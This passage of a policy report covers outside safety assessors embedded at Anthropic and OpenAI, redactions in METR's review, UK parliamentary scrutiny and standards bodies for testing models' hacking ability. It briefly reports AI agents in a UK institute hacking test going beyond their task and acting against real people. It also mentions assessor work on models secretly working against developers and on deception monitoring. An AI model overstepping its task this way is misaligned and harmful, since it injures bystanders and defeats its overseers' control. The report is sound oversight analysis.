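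On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stresses, but it can black out non-public information.

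OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four assessors. OpenAI may ask assessors to remove confidential information and to delay publication. The table draws on OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

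| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | What it may see | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Anything learned from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
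| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably test its monitoring later | Versions of the model from that run, with training, test and monitoring records | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
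| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Model internals | It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

This is much more access than outsiders had a year ago, but less than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on each request to see more.

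The assessors have protected their independence mainly by securing the right to disclose the limits of their work. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Goodfire is less clearly independent. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

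### What METR found, and what it couldn't publish

The first results from Anthropic came out on 5 November, and they are the best argument so far for giving assessors access. Anthropic had said in its public report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A factor of 2 is part of Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR read the private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that the company added that it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

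METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have learned this. Anthropic's statement gave them a more definite impression than the company's own researchers had, though it wasn't false.

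The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions and say which of them relied on redacted evidence. But it also writes that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, and readers can't check which one is right without seeing it.

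An earlier review shows that the formal terms don't predict how much a company removes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have blocked the whole review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. However, the reviewers had seen only the internal report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. More access will probably mean more redaction, and a company that wanted to look open could point to the access it gave while relying on redaction to withhold information.

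### The Commons report on verification

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten critical gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The second is that the government has no legal power to demand access to a model, and the third is the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation. The committee praises this work, but concludes that cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. It concedes that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law,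 which limits what new powers could achieve alone.

On 27 November the committee wrote to Anthropic about the METR report and asked why so much of it was redacted. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the hidden material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Anthropic would not show it to the committee either. That refusal is harder to justify than the redactions, because a parliamentary committee could presumably be trusted with some secrets that the public can't have. White accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. For now, outsiders have to rely on METR's staff to check Anthropic and can't fully verify their work.

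Commitments also have to be specific enough to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Even an assessor working inside a company with full access can't establish whether it has kept a promise to give safety "sufficient resources".

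### Did companies keep exact promises more often?

The White House study allows a rough test, because it gives a score for every indicator. The two commitments with the vaguest wording are probably those on researching harms to society and helping with its greatest challenges. Companies met 46% of the indicators under those two. The two most concrete are public reporting and rewards for people who report flaws, and there the figure is 58%. (Both percentages are calculated from the study's scores, and the choice of commitments is open to argument.)

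A gap of 12 points is small, and there is a larger one within the promise to publish reports. That promise lists seven things to include, all about equally specific. Companies met about 85% of the indicators for the four that concern a model's abilities, limitations and proper uses, but only a little over a third for the three that concern safety evaluations, risks to society and adversarial testing. Customers want to know what a product can do, and Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards companies for reporting capabilities. Companies' incentives seem to have mattered more than how precisely the promise was worded.

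The comparison has other weaknesses. When a promise was vague, the researchers had to set their own standard, and they gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum, so vague promises may have scored better than they deserved. Companies may also prefer to be exact about things they already do or can easily arrange, such as joining a forum, which would raise the scores of exact promises.

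Breaches of exact promises are also easier to spot. Outsiders could show that an xAI model exceeded the company's own limit for dishonesty because the limit was a number. OpenAI presents its pilot with assessors as fulfilling the White House accord's call for an independent assessor, and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausibly true. The pilot falls short only of Altman's more specific pledge. A simple count of broken promises could therefore make exact wording look worse than vague wording.

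The data show that exact wording makes it easier to check whether a promise was kept, but not whether exact promises are kept more often. A better study would have people rate how exact each promise is before anyone scores the companies, and would use evidence from inside the companies as well as their publications. The researchers who scored companies on the White House commitments could already supply part of this. Their two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the indicators on which they disagreed most often are probably the vaguest.

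## How do standards bodies differ on testing what a model can do?

Standards bodies differ mainly in what they produce. ISO and IEC, two international organisations that work together on AI, publish rules for managing a company. NIST, the American standards agency, mostly advises people on how to run a test. MLCommons, an industry consortium, builds tests. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a body that would require the most capable models to pass a test before release. No standards body has yet set a mandatory pass mark for a model's dangerous abilities.

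Learning to drive involves all four. A driving school can have rules for keeping records and handling complaints. Examiners have instructions so that candidates in Leeds and Cardiff get the same test. The test is a list of manoeuvres with a scoring system, and in Britain a candidate with more than 15 minor faults fails. A school can still turn out bad drivers even if it is well run, and careful supervision of the test is of limited use if the test leaves out motorways.

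| Product | Who makes it for AI | What a company can show by using it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for managing an organisation | ISO/IEC, CEN and CENELEC | It has policies, keeps records and reviews its own work |
| Rules for running a test well | NIST, the UK AI Security Institute and their international network, and to some extent ISO/IEC | Its test results are reliable enough for others to use |
| A benchmark | MLCommons, universities and the developers themselves | How its model compares with others |
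| A benchmark with a pass mark | Hassabis's proposed body, if it ever exists | Its model is acceptable to whoever chose the mark |

### Rules for managing a company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. A company that adopts it needs an AI policy, named people in charge, risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. Saxton (2026), in *ISO/IEC 42001*, breaks the standard into 65 items, the first two of which are understanding the organisation's context and identifying the parties with an interest in its work. The company must also decide and document how it will test its AI systems. The standard doesn't specify the tests or the scores, so two companies can hold the same certificate after running completely different tests.

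Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Many auditors already certify management systems, so a company could quickly hire one to meet the White House accord's December deadline. The company would learn whether it follows its own procedures, but not whether its controls would stop a model from breaking into another company's network.

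The ISO/IEC committee that wrote 42001 is also developing a series on AI testing, numbered 42119. One part, from 2025, applies general software testing methods to AI, and others are to cover topics such as red-teaming. The series explains how to design and document tests but does not provide any.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, compares formal standards with AI companies' frontier safety policies. Industries such as aviation and medical devices have used risk management standards for years, so those standards have well-developed terms and practices, which the companies' policies lack. But the AI standards predate general-purpose models, and committees update them less often than companies update their policies. The memo also finds that the AI standards are often abstract, and recommends combining the rigour of the standards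 with the companies' more specific ideas.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their standards may one day replace the EU code. Under the AI Act, developers can rely on the code only until there is a "harmonised standard", meaning one that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's official journal. Following such a standard protects a company more than signing the code does, because it gives the company a presumption of conformity. Regulators must assume that the company complies with whatever the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

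A successor to the code is probably years away. The Commission's first request for standards, in 2023, covered high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, but not general-purpose models. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for that work. Much of it concerns procedures, such as risk management and record-keeping, so a successor would probably look more like ISO/IEC 42001 than like a benchmark.

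### Advice on running a test

The US government's testing centre, part of NIST, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ("SI" is the new federal abbreviation for AI.) According to NIST, the centre helps industry write voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified tests for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons.

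The centre's remit is also political. It is meant to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. Its technical advice may still be excellent, but a European regulator would have reason to read it carefully before adopting it in a code.

The centre's main document on benchmarks is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), a January 2026 draft of voluntary guidance written mainly for technical staff. It describes three stages: deciding what to measure and choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. A public response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, praises the draft's treatment of AI agents, which includes limits on the computing, time and money an agent may use and rules for when to stop it.

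Those limits can change a result substantially. In an invented example, a model can exploit 30 of 100 software flaws if it may spend $10 on each, and 55 if it may spend $200. Both scores are correct, but a company that published only the first would look much safer, and a reader who didn't know the budget couldn't tell that the lower limit was the reason.

The number of attempts matters here as much as it does for filters. An attacker who runs a model ten times needs only one success, while a customer who wants dependable help repairing flaws cares how often a single attempt works. Researchers at Princeton raised agents' reliability with NIST in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Evaluators also need to estimate the uncertainty in scores to tell whether a two-point lead could be due to chance. In AI 800-3, a companion document on statistics, NIST applies a method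 to results from 22 models on three benchmarks and finds that it often measures this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), may be more useful to frontier developers. It is about how to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves what people can do, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. In a simple uplift test, 50 programmers try to break into a system with the model's help and 50 try without it. If 20 succeed with the model and 8 without it, the model has raised the success rate by 24 percentage points, or made it two and a half times as high. The result also depends on whether the second group may use search engines or older models.

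Companies currently make all of these choices themselves. Common guidance on uplift could make two companies' measurements comparable for the first time, though it couldn't settle how much uplift is acceptable.

A NIST draft from August 2026, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own tests instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all" ones. This method suits a hospital that wants to check a particular product, but it doesn't help anyone compare developers. NIST is also starting a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so the agency is beginning to run benchmarks as well as give advice about them.

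### The UK institute's offer to developers

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026. The institute argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially because risks now appear while a model is still in development. It wants new practices and controls for that stage, and plans to work them out with developers and other governments.

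According to the post, the institute is offering its expertise to an industry-wide effort, not trying to impose requirements. The resulting best practice "could later inform formal technical standards". Starting with best practice lets engineers try an approach, and change it if it doesn't work, before a committee votes on the wording.

The AI Security Institute also publishes tools. Its Engineering Playbook explains how to build a system for testing models and links to open-source code where it exists. The institute suggests that other organisations could use the playbook to build something similar to the institute. It has been more guarded about its tests. In early 2024, techUK (2024) reported that the institute would keep its methods and detailed results private to prevent manipulation.

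A recent accident has made running tests safely part of good testing. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone outside their task and acted against real people. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most testing around the start of October. The American centre has since published its own practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to a NIST list.

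The two institutes belong to a network that also has members in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers tests graded by computer, often using another language model, and links to the American draft. The ten members have very different policies on AI, but they have agreed on how to run a test. This is probably the easiest thing for them to agree on, because it doesn't involve failing anyone.

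### The benchmarks from MLCommons

MLCommons is known mostly for benchmarks of how fast computers train and run AI models. Its members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. In December 2024 it released a safety benchmark, AILuminate, which sends a chatbot requests in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. The first version had about 24,000 prompts, and MLCommons kept half of them private.

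MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark grades models from "poor" to "excellent". Most grades depend on how a model's rate of unacceptable answers compares with that of a reference built from openly available models. The top grade requires that fewer than one answer in a thousand be unacceptable. MLCommons doesn't treat any grade as a pass, but a code could require every signatory's model to be at least "good".

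The benchmark measures what a model is willing to answer and shows very little about what it can do. Like xAI's old limit on restricted questions, it can help assess a safeguard, but a separate test is needed to measure how dangerous the model would be without that safeguard.

### Hassabis's plan for a compulsory test

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by stockbrokers, that writes and enforces rules for them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put them out of business.

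The plan uses benchmarks to classify models and to review them before release. A model that reaches certain scores would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would be encouraged to publish technical details, vet key staff and pay for safety research. The developer would also share each model with the body up to 30 days before release. These reviews would be voluntary at first. Once the body had shown that its assessment worked, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. The body might update its tests every quarter, and would eventually write secret ones without the companies' help.

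Hassabis told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted this to happen within months, ideally before the end of the year. His two main rivals preferred other approaches. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the day it opened. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted a U.S.-led international forum modeled on the UN's nuclear agency.

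The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that a body like FINRA could be a reasonable answer but that the choice of institution "was never the hard part". That seems right, because Hassabis's plan doesn't define what counts as passing. The best models score highest on a test of hacking, so if a high score meant failure, no frontier company could release its main product. The pass mark would have to apply to the safeguards, or to the safeguards and the ability together, and he doesn't propose one for either.

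"Frontier-class" is also hard to define. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months before. Hassabis wants the qualifying scores to keep pace with progress and would exempt any model below them. If the scores rise quickly enough, an open model could be exempt even though the same hacking ability required a full review half a year earlier, and nobody can withdraw the model's weights once they are public. Keeping the scores fixed would soon leave the body with many models to test.

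ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* says that foreign companies have little reason to seek American approval unless they want to sell in the United States. China has called for a global organisation open to every country.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies meant to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

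The fullest account of its tasks comes from the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, where Li (2026), in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety organisation*, summarised The Information's report. The authority would:

- support tests by outsiders before a model's release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- work out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
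- accredit independent auditors

Accrediting auditors would fill a gap in the White House accord, which requires an auditor but doesn't specify who is qualified. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members thought the government's centre lacked the resources to do all the testing that frontier models need, and others presumably worried about duplicating its work. Meta and most developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of assessments, though the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

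The published plans don't give the authority any enforcement powers, as Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. This is the main difference from FINRA, whose strength comes from the law that requires brokers to join and the agency that supervises it. An AI company that left the new authority or was expelled could keep selling its models. In that respect, the authority would be more like the early Responsible Care programme for chemical makers than like FINRA.

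The companies initially wanted a federal supervisor. According to Li, the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

Bill Gates said self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, was also critical. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He has an interest in the matter because he sells competing models, but the rules he fears are a real possibility. Testing that costs $20 million a year would be a negligible expense for Google but a serious one for a small competitor. Somebody who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information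 that companies and politicians sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up organisations.

Li's list of possible advisers illustrates how few people know this field well. It includes Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though some people on the list had not yet been approached. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if Barnes advised a body that accredits assessors, that body would need someone else to decide whether to accredit METR.

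The companies don't seem to have announced a launch since September. The White House accord came five days after The Information's report. Its six signatories, including Meta and Nvidia, are also supposed to write standards. It isn't clear whether the authority will write the standards for all six or whether there will be two sets.

### How each approach would test for hacking

The ability to find and exploit software flaws is a good case for comparison because most of these bodies have some interest in it and a computer can often check the result. A tester typically gives the model a flawed program on an isolated machine. The model succeeds if it makes the program do something its security should prevent, such as reveal a hidden file.

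| Approach | Who writes the test | Are the tasks secret? | How often it changes | Pass mark | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | The company decides | When the company chooses | The company's own, if it sets one | The company should correct the problem; ignoring its own procedure puts its certificate at risk |
| A future European standard | Probably the company, under common rules | Not settled | Every few years, for the rules | Possible | The company must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act |
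| NIST's draft guidance | Whoever made the benchmark that the tester picks | Depends on the benchmark | Depends on the benchmark | None | Nothing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Largely its own staff | Mostly | As models improve | None in public | The company decides |
| MLCommons | The consortium, but AILuminate tests willingness and not skill | About half the prompts | With each new version | Grades only | A poor grade |
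| Hassabis's proposed body | The body, with companies' help at first | Eventually | Perhaps every quarter | Yes, once compulsory | No release in the United States |
| Standards Authority | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | No penalty announced |

Keeping test tasks secret matters more for hacking than for most abilities. Testing with new flaws keeps a model from relying on solutions it read during training. But a tester who finds a flaw in widely used software ought to tell the people who can repair it, and the flaw is no longer secret once they publish the repair. A good hacking test therefore needs a constant supply of new tasks, so an annual budget for skilled researchers may matter more here than the wording of any standard.

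The last column shows that these bodies do different jobs, so it is misleading to treat them as competitors. If a model exploited 80 of 100 new flaws, a company following ISO/IEC 42001 would record the result and follow its own written procedure. The UK institute would tell the company the result and perhaps suggest better safeguards. Only Hassabis's body could keep the model off the market, and only after its reviews had become compulsory.

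### Why they work so differently

ISO and IEC work by consensus among national standards bodies, and a new standard commonly takes about three years. To pass the main vote, it needs the support of at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. ISO then reviews each standard at least every five years. The best score on a hard AI benchmark can go from almost nothing to almost perfect in the time it takes to write a standard. A committee that knows this will sensibly leave the benchmark out and write that the organisation should choose suitable tests, which is partly why standards have the abstract wording that frustrates engineers.

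A benefit of the slow procedure is that China, the United States and European countries all vote on the same text. That would be hard to achieve with a code hosted by any one government.

A document's legal role also affects how freely a body can publish it. A European harmonised standard changes what a regulator has to prove, so companies and governments argue over each sentence. NIST's guidance isn't binding, so the agency was able to release its draft on benchmarks with a 60-day comment period. The UK institute has even more freedom because it can publish blog posts without a vote.

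Access to models explains much of the remaining difference between standards bodies. A committee of national delegates never sees an unreleased model, whereas the British and American institutes often do, by agreement with developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that the UK institute's access is under threat. If the institute began announcing that models had failed, some companies might stop giving it access. Neither institute has given this as a reason for not setting pass marks, though their staff have probably considered it. Open models don't require such agreements, because anyone can download the weights. The American centre has assessed two from China, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2.

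The bodies also differ in who funds them. Taxpayers fund the two institutes, which keeps them independent of companies but not of politicians. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Trump administration planned to move three senior officials out of the American centre. ISO earns part of its income by selling its standards, and MLCommons depends largely on its members. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money for the body he proposes, because it would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The law requires thousands of firms to pay FINRA's fees. But if three companies split the cost of a voluntary authority equally and one left after a bad result, the budget would fall by a third.

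### What a code gains by pointing to a standard

A code's drafters can save a lot of work by referring to another organization's standard, but what they get depends on which of the four products they choose.

If a code required certification to ISO/IEC 42001, outsiders could check compliance within minutes by asking for the certificate, and auditors who can issue one already exist. The requirement would ensure that each company has a proper management system, but it would provide no information about any model. A certificate could also cover just part of a company's work, so the code would have to state that the certificate must include frontier development.

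Guidance on testing would improve the evidence that companies already have to produce. A line such as "report every hacking test with its budget, number of attempts and margin of error" would take companies little effort to follow and make their results much easier to compare. It would also have made the written explanations in the EU code's third draft easier to compare. But a company could follow such guidance and still release a dangerous model, because the guidance doesn't limit how dangerous a released model can be.

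If a code named a benchmark, anyone could rank the signatories on the same measure, but the code would be tied to a test that may be useless in a year. The code could instead name an organisation, for instance by requiring scores on "the current hacking benchmark" of a body like MLCommons. But that organisation, which may depend on the signatories for money, could then change what the code requires without asking anyone else.

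A pass mark would give a code its clearest result, because a model either reaches it or doesn't. It would also move the decision about acceptable risk from the company to whoever sets the mark, which is an improvement if that body is independent and competent. If the companies run the body, they would still be choosing their own limit, but jointly and with the appearance of official approval. A common limit could at least stop one company from setting a looser limit than the others, though it might settle at a level that the least careful member can accept.

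Whichever product it chooses, a code has to state whether it means a dated edition or the latest one. If it cites the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001, signatories know exactly what they have agreed to. Citing the latest edition keeps the code up to date, but a company's lawyers may refuse to sign a promise that other people can rewrite. A dated edition is usually fine for a management standard that changes every five years or so, but it would be nearly useless for a hacking test. There, the code would need to use the latest version and give signatories a fixed period, perhaps three months, to object or adapt before each change applies to them.
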